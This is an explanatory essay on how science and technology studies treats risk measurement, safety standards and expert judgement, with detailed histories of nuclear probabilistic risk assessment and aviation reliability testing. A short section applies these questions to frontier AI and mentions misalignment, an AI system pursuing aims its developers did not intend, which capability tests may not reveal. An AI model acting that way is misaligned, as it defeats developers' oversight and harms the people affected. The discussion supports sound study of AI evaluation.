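# How societies measure technological risk, set safety standards and explain expert judgement: the questions of science and technology studies, and their use for advanced AI

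## What does science and technology studies ask about risk?

Science and technology studies (STS) is the academic study of how people make scientific knowledge and technology, and how both change the societies they come from. Its methods come from sociology, anthropology, history, philosophy, linguistics and political science. *From ‘Implications’ to ‘Dimensions’* quotes the field's handbook, which defines the subject as the "origins, dynamics, and consequences of science and technology". STS research typically takes the form of a case study. A researcher follows one laboratory, accident or regulatory dispute in detail and builds a theory from it, whereas other social scientists might start with a theory and look for cases to test it on.

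The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *What is STS?* traces the field to the years between the world wars and the early Cold War, when historians, sociologists and some scientists became interested in how science, technology and society affect one another. The best-known result was Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which encouraged scholars to see scientific facts as the results of people's work in particular social conditions. In the 1970s some of these scholars took up questions that had been left to philosophers. Sheila Jasanoff, who founded the Harvard programme, recalls in a 2022 Social Science Space podcast, *Sheila Jasanoff on Science and Technology Studies*, that it took "a kind of arrogance" to propose studying truth as something a society produces.

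According to the Harvard programme, STS today has two streams. The first is the study of science and technology as social institutions. Its researchers ask what makes a fact credible, how a new discipline gets started and whether there is such a thing as the scientific method. The second is the study of technology's effects and how societies try to control it. Its researchers ask who should take part in technical decisions and whether anyone should be able to patent a form of life. The programme's list of questions for this second stream ends with "how should societies measure risks and set safety standards" and how experts should explain the reasons for their judgements to the public.

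Each of these three questions has its own body of research. To measure a risk, someone has to turn a danger into a figure or a ranking. Setting a standard requires someone to decide how much danger is allowed. STS scholars who study this decision look at regulatory science, the research and expert review that supports a regulator's decision, and boundary work, the effort to separate science from things like policy. Much of the argument about explaining expert judgement concerns the deficit model, the assumption that people distrust a technology because they know too little about it.

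### Reactors, pesticides and the growth of risk regulation

Governments used to regulate industry mainly through prices, rates and routes. Jasanoff's *Technological Risk and Cultures of Rationality* describes how, in the second half of the twentieth century, they also took on public health, worker safety, consumer protection and the environment, which required far more science. New specialities such as cancer risk assessment developed to supply it. Jasanoff's *The Songlines of Risk* (1999) reports that since the early 1970s risk has been the subject of many inquiries, court decisions and guidance documents, and has gained its own journals, professional societies and university departments.

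Nuclear power and synthetic chemicals did much to bring this about, partly because their dangers were hard to estimate in the usual way, from records of past harm. Insurers can count house fires, but in the 1960s there was no comparable record of major accidents at commercial reactors, and a cancer caused by a chemical may take decades to appear. Experts had to estimate the harm from models and animal tests, and other experts could challenge their estimates.

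The public also had reason to ask who was estimating the risks. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Department of Agriculture, which environmentalists thought was dominated by farming businesses, regulated pesticides. In the 1970s the government moved nuclear regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and pesticide regulation to the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Jasanoff argues that an agency that both promotes and regulates an industry tends to accept more risk than one that only regulates it. Her later example is Britain's agriculture ministry, which many people think underestimated how easily "mad cow disease" could spread because it also wanted to help the beef industry and avoid a panic.

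Bigger or newer dangers do not fully explain the timing. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books observed that popular causes had created the profession of risk analysis, and that old hazards such as coal mining, smoking and drinking had not. One of the books under review, *Risk and Culture* (1982), by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, describes a people in Zaire who live with fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but single out three of their dangers for worry and action. Douglas and Wildavsky asked why a society picks some dangers and leaves others alone, and they looked for the answer in how the society organises itself. Their question is also worth asking about nuclear power and pesticides, though a danger can become a popular cause and still be as bad as people fear.

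### Hazard, risk, standard, expert

The US National Academies distinguish "hazard" from "risk", though the two words mean much the same in everyday speech. A hazard is something with the potential to do harm, and its size depends on how many people it could harm and how badly. Risk also includes the probability that the harm will happen. A full tank of chlorine at a waterworks is a hazard to everyone living nearby, even if the tank is sound. The risk also depends on how likely the tank is to leak, so a better valve lowers the risk without changing the hazard.

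A safety standard is a written rule or agreed level that says how safe a product or activity must be, or what someone must do to make it safe. Some standards specify the design, such as a rule that cars must have air bags. Others set the required result and leave the method open, such as an emissions limit for a power station. Standards can be laws, official guidelines, or rules that an industry has agreed to impose on itself.

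An expert is someone with a recognised qualification, from training or experience, to judge some matter. Jasanoff adds in her Social Science Space interview that a qualification also marks the limits of what its holder knows. A lay person is anyone without that qualification, so a reactor engineer is a lay person on the subject of pesticides. Countries differ on what qualifies someone to advise a government. Jasanoff finds that American agencies choose advisers mostly for technical competence, while other industrial countries more often want a committee that represents government, industry and labour.

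### When nobody knows the odds

The definition of risk assumes that somebody can put a probability on the harm, but often nobody can. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. His meaning of "risk" is narrower than the one in the last few paragraphs. Later writers added ignorance, for cases in which people do not even know what could go wrong. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* gives examples with dates, in case studies of hazards and of regulators' responses, which often came late.

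Asbestos has been a case of risk since 1965, because scientists know that the dust causes lung disease and cancer, and they know the probabilities. Antibiotics in animal feed were a case of uncertainty from 1969 until at least the time the agency was writing, because people knew that the practice might make the drugs fail in human patients, but not how likely that was. The agency's example of ignorance is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Before 1974 they seemed inert and harmless, and no assessment gave a probability that they would damage the ozone layer, because nobody had thought of that harm.

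A substance can move from one of these states to another. Asbestos appears twice in the agency's scheme, which classes its link to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, as ignorance until 1959. This sorting relies partly on hindsight, since a chemist in 1970 would have called CFCs safe without recognising any ignorance about them.

Each state calls for a different response. Where people know the odds, they can cut exposure in proportion. Where they know the harm but not the odds, the agency suggests they may cut exposure anyway. For ignorance, it recommends long-term monitoring, attention to warning signs such as a chemical's persistence in the environment, and less dependence on any single technology.

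Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher who has sat on several British advisory bodies, agrees in *Keep it complex* (2010) that probability is a suitable tool for road and airline statistics, consumer products in normal use and familiar diseases. But he argues that officials want one definite answer, so committees express uncertainty and ignorance as a risk estimate and leave out dissenting views. From his experience of setting standards for toxic substances, he thinks it would often be more accurate to let the experts disagree and record why. Such a report is harder to act on. Civil servants told him that findings in that form would be "absolutely no use" to them, though the cabinet minister who eventually saw the findings liked them.

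### A figure that people produce

STS scholars treat a risk figure as something people produce under particular conditions, even when the odds are measurable. *The Psychology of risk* illustrates this with an example from two earlier analysts in which nobody disputes the data. (Its author, Paul Slovic, is a psychologist, but the psychology and STS literatures draw on each other.) Between 1950 and 1970, coal mines became much safer as measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous as measured by accidental deaths per employee. Both can be true because deaths per ton can fall when each miner produces much more coal, even if a miner's own chance of dying rises slightly. A government that needs a certain amount of coal has reason to prefer the first measure and a union leader the second, and they cannot use the accident records to settle which is right.

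Assessments involve many choices like this. In chemical risk assessment, Jasanoff notes, analysts usually consider one substance at a time. They rarely capture the combined effect of several exposures, and they play down habits that increase the risk, such as smoking among asbestos workers. Those simplifications lower the estimate. Another makes industry look worse than it otherwise might. The biochemist Bruce Ames has argued for years that most industrial chemicals matter far less than identical or similar substances that occur naturally in food. Since these choices do not all favor the same side, finding them in an assessment does not prove that its author was for or against industry.

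Institutions also influence how countries regulate risk. In *Risk and Regulation*, Jasanoff recalls that her first STS project compared how the United States and three European countries controlled cancer-causing chemicals. American regulators relied more on formal models and numbers. One likely reason, which Jasanoff discusses elsewhere, is that American courts can strike down an agency's decision as arbitrary, and officials can show a judge a calculation. She also finds that countries with much the same evidence still make different rules. Two governments may accept the same estimate and disagree about what to do, perhaps for economic reasons. France, for example, depends heavily on nuclear power and has seen fairly muted protest against it. Jasanoff accepts that such explanations work in some cases, but doubts that they can account for national styles that persist from one issue to the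 next.

Slovic writes in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) that "danger is real, but risk is socially constructed". Douglas took a similar view. According to *Cultural Theory and Risk A Review*, she accepted the technical procedures for identifying hazards and objected only when people moved from "this is a hazard" to "this is what we must do about it" as if no political choice came in between. The sociologist Barry Barnes conceded that some work in the field leaves the impression that reality has nothing to do with what counts as knowledge, and he blamed "over-enthusiastic sociological analysis". Sudall, who quotes Barnes in *Constructive Critique* (2022), complains that scholars who make such bold claims backpedal when they should say clearly what they mean.

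He has a point, and Slovic's coal case is an example. But the case does not support Slovic's stronger claim that "there is no such thing as 'real risk' or 'objective risk'". Both of the coal figures are correct, and anyone with the records can check them. People chose what to count. An unemployment rate is similar. The government decides who counts as looking for work, yet the rate can be right or wrong, and the people without jobs exist either way. In this modest sense, it is hard to deny that people produce risk figures, but some figures can still be better than others.

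Many scientists and officials would still say that this approach misses the main problem. In what Jasanoff calls the realist view, risk is a by-product of real processes, experts can measure it, and governments that handle it badly do so out of ignorance, incompetence or a lack of political will. Stephen Breyer, an American judge who later joined the Supreme Court, made this case in lectures at Harvard in 1992. He argued that agencies were regulating negligible risks at enormous cost, and that irrational public fears had too much influence on their priorities. He proposed a small, prestigious and partly independent group of officials to bring consistency to the whole government. Jasanoff answers with the history of the EPA. Lawsuits and political attacks had badly damaged its credibility by the early 1980s, and it had to open its scientific advice to outside view to win some of it back. Her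 answer is strong on whether insulated experts can earn trust, but it doesn't address Breyer's claim that the money was going to the wrong risks.

### The same questions about AI

People now ask the same three questions about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers and outside testers run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, such as break into a computer network, and use the results as evidence about the harm it could cause. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own rules, or a law, require stronger safeguards, so it serves partly as a safety standard. Another worry is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. A capability test does not by itself reveal misalignment, since two models with the same skills may use them for different purposes. As with reactors in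 the 1960s, there is no accident record from which to estimate the odds of the worst harms people fear, and some possible harms may not have been identified. The companies that build the models also carry out many of the tests and write many of the thresholds, which is why the old complaint about the Atomic Energy Commission has come up again. When a company's experts decide that a model is safe enough to release, most of the people affected cannot check the decision and have only the reasons the company gives them.

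## How is the risk of a technology turned into a number?

Nuclear reactors rarely have major accidents, but their pumps, valves and relays fail fairly often, as do similar parts in other industries, and people keep records of these failures. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of a major accident from these smaller failures. Analysts combine the probabilities that parts, people and safeguards will fail, and usually also estimate how much harm the accident would cause.

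The idea of calculating a reactor's risk came before anyone could do it. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes a 1953 memorandum from the statistics director at Hanford, the plutonium works that General Electric ran for the US government. The director described a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, and proposed studying each link separately and then combining the results. Eight months later General Electric concluded that it could not produce realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining all the ways a reactor might fail, and its statisticians and reactor engineers didn't know each other's fields.

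### From a burst pipe to an accident frequency

Analysts first list the initiating events, the faults or mishaps that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. For each one, they draw an event tree, a diagram that runs forward in time and branches wherever a safeguard might work or fail. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over from the Atomic Energy Commission, includes a simplified tree that begins with a large break in a reactor's cooling pipes. What happens next depends on electric power, the emergency cooling system, the equipment for removing escaped radioactivity, and the containment, which is the sealed building around the reactor. Four safeguards that can each work or fail give 16 possible paths, but the last three need electricity, so the eight paths in which the power fails reduce to one.

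To find the frequency of a branch, analysts multiply the frequency of the burst pipe by the probability of each success or failure that follows. They calculate the probability that a system fails with a second kind of diagram, the fault tree, which runs backward from the failure to its possible causes. Engineers at Bell Labs devised fault trees in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme, according to NRC historian Thomas Wellock in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021). Causes join at two kinds of gate. At an "and" gate, all the causes must occur together, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. At an "or" gate, any one of them is enough, and the analyst can add their probabilities when these are small.

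Take an invented cooling system with one power supply and two pumps, either of which can do the job alone. The system fails if both pumps fail or if the power fails. If each pump fails 1 time in 100, and the power supply 1 time in 1,000, the chance of failure is:

(1/100 × 1/100) + 1/1,000 = 11/10,000

Ten of those eleven chances come from the power supply, so a third pump would barely lower the total. A second, separate power supply would cut it to about 1 in 10,000.

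Failure rates come from records where there are any. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) admits in its public guide, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), that the data have many gaps, which engineers fill by judgement. To estimate how often an operator will make a mistake, analysts may look up error rates for similar tasks elsewhere or run an experiment. They may also take the error rate for a slightly different task and adjust it for whatever makes this one easier or harder.

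Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, defend the use of expert opinion in risk calculations by comparing it to the odds in horse racing. The odds at the start of a race are the opinions of experienced people, and over the long run they agree remarkably well with the results. People who set odds see a great many races, though. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues accept expert opinion about familiar kinds of failure, but want extra caution where nobody has any experience, as with the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel.

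Finally, analysts add up the frequencies of all the branches that end in the same way. If the end is a melted core, the sum is the core melt frequency, which they usually give per reactor per year. To estimate deaths, the *Reactor Safety Study* also combined possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data, in 140,000 different ways.

### When one cause disables two safeguards

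HSE's guide has a simple example of the multiplication. Suppose that the main pumps feeding water to a reactor's boilers fail about once in 100 years of operation. The reactor could then overheat, so instruments should detect the failure and shut it down. Shutdown systems are very reliable, and HSE gives this one a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each time the reactor needs it. The chance that both fail is:

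1/100 per year × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000 per year

HSE would ask for no further precautions against a danger this remote, unless something that affects the pumps could also affect the shutdown system.

That exception can change the answer greatly, because multiplying is only correct if the two failures are independent. Suppose that 1 pump failure in 1,000 has a cause that also disables the shutdown system, such as a fire that burns through the cables of both. The frequency of double failures from this shared cause is 1/100 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000 a year, about 100 times the first result. Making the shutdown system ten times more reliable against its ordinary faults would not help much, since nearly all of the danger now comes from the shared cause. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is also very hard to check, because the reactor would have a double failure of this kind only once in 100,000 years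 on average.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, or in older documents a common-mode failure. Duplicate parts protect against random breakdowns but often not against a shared cause. In the next part of HSE's example, the reactor shuts down correctly but the fuel still gives off heat, so the plant needs an emergency supply of water. If the emergency system is not reliable enough, the assessor will probably insist on two. But a power cut could stop both, so the assessor may then ask for one electric system and one that runs on steam. This remedy, which engineers call diversity, works well for simple devices but less well for complicated ones. In software experiments, programmers working independently on the same problem sometimes made similar mistakes.

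Estimates can differ enormously depending on how analysts treat shared causes of failure. In the late 1960s American engineers argued about the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when it had to. Wellock reports that General Electric put it at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, called the figure "nonsense". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave estimates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. A shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. General Electric seems to have left shared causes out of its estimate almost entirely.

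### Farmer's curve

A single accident frequency doesn't distinguish a small leak from a catastrophe. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, proposed that designers plot a range of accidents on a graph, with frequency on one axis and consequence on the other. He measured consequence by the release of iodine-131, a radioactive substance that escapes in reactor accidents. He drew a limit line across the graph that required accidents with larger releases to be rarer.

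The simplest limit would keep frequency times release constant, so that an accident ten times as large must be ten times as rare. Farmer thought that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he made his limit stricter for large ones. A British engineer who worked with the curve in 1968 recalls, in a reader's comment on the NRC's online history *The Reactor Safety Study*, that its original slope was −3/2. On this kind of graph, that slope means an accident ten times as large must be about 32 times as rare.

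The engineer couldn't use the curve to design a reactor in its original form. He says he persuaded Farmer to change the slope to −1 and to accept an analysis of the whole plant. One reason to want the second change is that a plant with fifty possible accidents, each just under the limit, is more dangerous than a plant with only one. As for the slope, no amount of data on pumps and valves could have told Farmer what it should be, because it expresses a judgement about how much worse one disaster is than many small accidents. (Regulators also have to decide how high to set the limit, which is a question about tolerable risk.)

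### The Reactor Safety Study

The Atomic Energy Commission had a political reason to want a probability for reactor accidents. In 1957, one of its laboratories estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, but nobody could calculate how likely such an accident was. By the time the laboratory began an update in 1964, reactors were larger, and the estimate eventually rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths.

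The Commission tried to put these deaths in context by estimating the probability of an accident, but neither of its two estimates was much use. Planning Research Corporation, working from very limited data, could show only that a reactor would have a major accident at most once every 500 years on average, which would allow up to two a year among 1,000 reactors. The other estimate was so optimistic that even its most pessimistic figure implied that a reactor running since the time of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The Commission did not publish the update.

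By the early 1970s a senator and antinuclear groups were asking to see it. The Commission offered a new study instead, and in 1972 recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct it. Saul Levine, a member of the Commission's staff, ran it from day to day. The Commission's general manager hoped that the new report would "bury" the 1957 one. James Ramey, a commissioner who strongly supported nuclear power, added a section comparing its risks with those of cars, aeroplanes and lifts. When colleagues discussed whether to estimate deaths, he joked, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." Levine thought that risk assessment could help regulators with hard technical problems, such as the dispute over shutdown systems.

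The study took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. Rasmussen's team examined two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980. The NRC published the final version in October 1975 as WASH-1400. The team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, which is 1 in 200 per year for 100 reactors. It expected most core melts to do little harm outside the plant, because the containment would hold back much of the radioactivity, at least for a time.

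The executive summary compared reactors with other dangers. A person's yearly chance of dying was 1 in 4,000 in a car accident, 1 in 2 million from lightning and 1 in 5 billion from a reactor accident. There were also figures for disasters that kill many people at once:

| Cause (United States) | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane crash | once in 2 years | once in 2,000 years |
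| Fire | once in 7 years | once in 200 years |
| Hurricane | once in 5 years | once in 25 years |
| Earthquake | once in 20 years | once in 50 years |
| Meteorite | once in 100,000 years | once in 1 million years |
| 100 reactors | once in 100,000 years | once in 1 million years |

The comparison has two serious problems. The figures for aeroplanes and hurricanes come largely from records of things that happened, but the reactor figures come from a calculation with large uncertainties. The table also leaves out most of the people a reactor accident might kill, because it counts only deaths soon after the accident. For an accident with a one-in-a-million yearly chance at any one reactor, the team estimated 170 extra cancers a year, continuing at a declining rate for a few decades, which could total several thousand. The team said it counted only early deaths because it had no long-term data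 for the other kinds of disaster. This is a fair reason, but a reader who looked only at the charts would not learn about the cancers.

The team also left out sabotage because it found no convincing way to estimate its probability. It declined to say whether the risk was acceptable because it thought that judgement belonged to "a broader segment of society".

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

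Critics attacked the report, and Congressman Morris Udall asked for an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC instead set up a technical review group under the physicist Harold Lewis that included both critics and defenders of the study. The group published its findings in September 1978.

Lewis and colleagues called the method "sound" but the report inscrutable, and wrote that its error bounds were "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team had claimed that its core melt figure was accurate to within a factor of five. The reviewers thought the true uncertainty was larger, but could not say by how much, or whether the figure was too high or too low. The team had probably underestimated failures with a shared cause, which would make the figure too low. But it had also given operators little credit for improvising, as they did during the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, which would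 make the figure too high.

The reviewers' worst example concerned control rods, which stop the reaction when they enter the core. The team needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail, and it knew that a single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail 1 time in a trillion. If 1 failure in 100 affected every rod, all three would fail 1 time in a million. The team had no good way to choose between these figures, so it multiplied them and took the square root:

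√(1/1,000,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000) = 1/1,000,000,000

An ordinary average of the same two figures would be about 1 in 2 million, or 500 times higher. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," Lewis and colleagues wrote. The procedure probably changed the study's estimate for the whole shutdown system by much less than a factor of 500. The reviewers made their own estimate from a fault found during a test at a German reactor, and the result was only four or five times the study's.

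In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the executive summary, saying the summary might leave readers with "a misplaced confidence in the validity of the risk estimates". Tom Murley, who later directed the NRC's reactor regulation office, recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

On 28 March 1979 the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. The accident began much like HSE's example of the emergency water supply. The pumps in the plant's secondary cooling system failed and the reactor shut down, but the backup pumps did not work, because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened as designed, but it then stuck open and cooling water escaped. The control panel indicated that the valve was closed. The operators misunderstood what was happening and turned off pumps that the core needed.

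The accident was a small loss of coolant made worse by human error, and Rasmussen's team had listed both among the main contributors to the risk. Before their study, engineers had worried most about a sudden break in a large pipe. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect the new priorities. Official inquiries after the accident called for more use of risk assessment. By 1982 the NRC's chairman considered risk assessment important in licensing, in writing requirements, in new designs, and in deciding what to research and inspect.

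The team had not predicted the exact sequence. Its analysis of Surry did not include operators turning off necessary pumps because they had misread a meter, and the reactor at Three Mile Island was a different design from another manufacturer. If anything, the accident suggests that the team's core melt figure of 1 in 20,000 a year was too low. At the time of the Lewis review, NRC staff had counted 659 years of operation for reactors of this general type, in the United States and abroad. If the team's figure were right, the chance of a core melt in that time would be only about 3 per cent. However, one partial melt is little evidence, and it may have been bad luck.

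### Weak points and totals

Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment often agree that the totals are unreliable. They value it because it makes engineers go through a plant systematically and shows them where to spend their effort. At one of the plants in the *Reactor Safety Study*, the largest contribution to the core melt probability came from a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow only one way. By the time of the Lewis review, the owners of the affected reactors had dealt with the problem. The *Reactor Safety Study* also identified the loss of all electric power as an important danger, and the NRC eventually made a rule about it in 1988.

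A ranking can be right even when the total is wrong, which supports this argument. In the invented cooling system, suppose that all the failure rates are three times higher than estimated. The total rises from 11 to 39 in 10,000, but the power supply is still the main weakness. The ranking is less secure if only some of the rates are wrong. If each pump actually fails 4 times in 100, and the power supply is as reliable as estimated, the pumps become the larger problem. And if the analyst has forgotten some way for the system to fail, the ranking will not include it.

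The study also estimated that meltdowns were more likely than the agency that paid for it had believed. Nuclear experts had long assumed that the chance of a major accident was about one in a million a year, and Rasmussen's rough early estimate was similar when the commissioners approved the full study in 1973. After more detailed work, his team's 1974 draft put the figure for a core melt at 1 in 17,000. This was unwelcome to the agency, which wanted to promote nuclear power, but its wish to reassure people affected the executive summary far more than the analysis.

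Many of the more favourable assessments of the study come from the NRC or people close to it. Robert Budnitz, who sat on the Lewis review and then became a senior NRC official, said in 2015 that the team's accident frequencies were "more or less right". The Lewis review is better evidence for the method, because its members included critics of the study and still recommended wider use of fault and event trees. But one of them, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show, with high confidence, that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit that experience had already set. The same doubt applies to proving that very rare failures are rare in other technologies.

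HSE similarly says that it would be wrong to take the totals literally. If assessors put the chance of a serious failure at 1 in a million, the figure means that the failure is roughly a hundred times less likely than something people can judge from experience, such as dying in a road accident this year, which HSE puts at about 1 in 10,000. HSE still requires the calculation for any new nuclear plant. An inspector can use it to ask "what if?" about each safeguard and to see whether one part of a design is much weaker than the rest.

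Since the 1970s, the NRC has had more failure data and has put more effort into peer review. It published a draft assessment of five plants in 1987, and substantially changed both the analysis and the report after outsiders commented. The final version, published in 1990, gave results similar to Rasmussen's but found the plants somewhat safer. Analysts have also extended the method to fires, earthquakes and floods, and to reactors that are not running at full power.

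In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using probabilistic risk assessment in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allow. If a plant's owner wants to change the terms of its licence, for example, the NRC can consider how the change would affect the calculated risk. The calculation supplements the older engineering rules, which require several layers of protection. In 2012 an NRC report proposed basing the whole system of regulation on managing risk, but by 2016 the NRC had taken no policy action on the proposal.

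## Can anyone show in advance that a catastrophe is very unlikely?

An army can learn how reliable a new rifle is by giving it to soldiers and counting how often it jams. Nobody would accept this method for a nuclear reactor or a jetliner, so regulators want evidence that these machines are safe before anyone uses them. John Downer, who teaches science and technology studies at the University of Bristol, argues in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that tests and calculations cannot really provide this evidence. He also has to explain why jetliners have turned out to be about as reliable as their makers said they would be.

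### How long a test would have to be

American regulators require each safety-critical system on a jetliner to have a mean time to failure of more than a billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show why this requirement is less extreme than it sounds. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a system that only just meets it has about a 1 in 10 chance of failing catastrophically on one of them, and every aircraft has many such systems.

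A billion hours is more than 114,000 years, and even a perfect test of that length would be too short. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). Testers who see no failures can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would have given a perfect run less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest rate they cannot rule out is:

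e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule to surgeons. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can conclude from that record alone only that the risk of death is probably below 1 in 100.

To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, testers would need 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Manufacturers can test many copies at once, but 1,000 copies would still need 342 years. Ten copies that ran without failure for a year would show only that the system probably fails less than once in 29,000 hours.

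The rule gives a pessimistic limit, and people often know more than the test has told them. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* advises them to be "candid" rather than "conservative" and to use all the information they have. An engineer who tests a new valve for a year has usually seen a great many other valves. But when the required failure rate is extremely low, nearly all the confidence has to come from this other knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is then:

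t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running another million. An observer who concludes from so short a test that the program has an even chance of running a million hours without a failure must have more or less believed it was that reliable before the test.

### Redundancy and proof

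Engineers usually get past this limit with redundancy, adding spare parts that can take over when others fail. They test each part in a laboratory and multiply the failure probabilities, which gives a figure far lower than any test could show directly.

The multiplication is valid only if the parts don't share a cause of failure, and testing cannot easily confirm this. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give an example from their work at NASA. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system fails only if at least two versions fail together. Each version fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the system fails about 3 times in 100 million hours. But if the teams have made similar mistakes, two versions might fail together once in 100,000 hours, and a year of testing would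 still have a better than 90 per cent chance of showing no joint failure. The testers might then report a failure rate more than 300 times too low. Checking directly for joint failures would mean testing the whole system for as long as a system with no redundancy.

Aviation's billion-hour requirement leaves out software faults. Littlewood and Strigini quote an industry standard whose drafters found no way to estimate such faults that they could trust at the level required. The standard relies instead on good practice and documentation.

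Even a sound mathematical proof shows only that a design fits a formal description. If the description leaves out something important about the real world, the proof will not reveal it. Experts may also dispute whether a design has been proved correct at all. In the 1980s, British defence researchers designed a microchip called VIPER and tried to prove its design correct. According to *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), *New Scientist* called it "the mathematically perfect chip", but computer scientists in Cambridge and Texas later sharply criticised the claim of proof. A businessman who had licensed the technology sued the Ministry of Defence, but his company failed before the case reached a hearing.

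### Fresh birds and volcanic ash

Testers check whether a jet engine can survive hitting birds by running it at full power and firing dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still argue about which species to use, how many birds, and how fast to fire them. A test always differs from real use in countless ways, and testers have to judge which differences matter. Philosophers call this the problem of relevance. Testers can study any difference they think of, but they cannot check that they have thought of them all. Tests of AI models have the same problem.

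Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, describes a danger to aircraft engines that everyone had missed. A Boeing 747 has four engines and can fly fairly safely on one. The industry thought the failure of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In June 1982, ash from a volcano stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. They restarted after the aircraft dropped below the ash cloud, and the crew landed safely. Running the engines for longer in clean air would not have revealed the danger.

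Nuclear missiles raise the same problem, since nobody can rehearse a nuclear war. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how Americans came to believe particular figures for their missiles' accuracy. According to Downer, MacKenzie found that engineers who worked on the tests privately doubted that the results would carry over to real use, because they knew how many assumptions the tests relied on. They were well placed to judge and had little obvious reason to belittle their own work. Accuracy should also be easier to test than the chance of a rare catastrophe, because every test flight produces a measurement.

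Politicians and officials used doubts about missile accuracy for very different ends. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a reading group's blog post, mentions that Barry Goldwater made them an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign. Loukissas (2006), in *Reading Response*, quotes MacKenzie's list of what people used the doubts to support, which includes manned bombers, larger warheads and a more dovish defence policy. Loukissas complains that MacKenzie gives readers no way to choose between rival interpretations. The complaint is reasonable, because some estimates of where a missile will land must be better than others.

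Political pressure can also change the tests themselves. *Ballistic missile defence and the politics of testing* examines an American system that the government deployed early, partly so that engineers could learn by using it. After several failed flights, the tests became less demanding because the programme needed public successes.

### Why jetliners are so reliable

New jetliners rarely crash for reasons nobody foresaw, though such crashes should be fairly common if tests and calculations are this weak. Downer cites an estimate that someone who took one randomly chosen airline flight a day would need about 19,000 years to reach a 50% chance of dying in a crash, which is a risk of about 1 in 10 million per flight.

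Downer's explanation is that regulators officially rely on tests and calculations, but in practice rely on how earlier jetliners have performed in service. They satisfy themselves that the changes in a new model will not make it worse, and assume that it will be about as reliable as the old ones.

The method needs a long service record. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft, often for more than 20 hours a day. The fleet in Littlewood and Strigini's example would fly roughly 100 million hours in 30 years. Even a perfect record could not confirm the billion-hour figure for any one system. But if each aircraft had 100 critical systems, the fleet would accumulate 10 billion system-hours, enough to support the figure for the average system.

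The record also has to apply to the next aircraft, so manufacturers change their designs slowly. Electronic flight controls and composite materials were expected to save weight and fuel, but manufacturers adopted them only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Two other researchers found that many aviation engineers regarded the change to composites as radical. Downer takes this as a sign of how conservative the engineers are. He may be right, but if even changes that engineers call radical count as evidence of caution, it is hard to see what would count as evidence against his view.

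Finally, the industry investigates its accidents, sometimes searching the ocean floor for years to find a cause. After two De Havilland Comets crashed in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that stress had concentrated at the corners of their rectangular windows and started cracks. Pressure tests had not revealed the problem. Jetliners now have rounded windows. Such specific lessons are useful only while aircraft stay much the same, which is another reason to change designs slowly.

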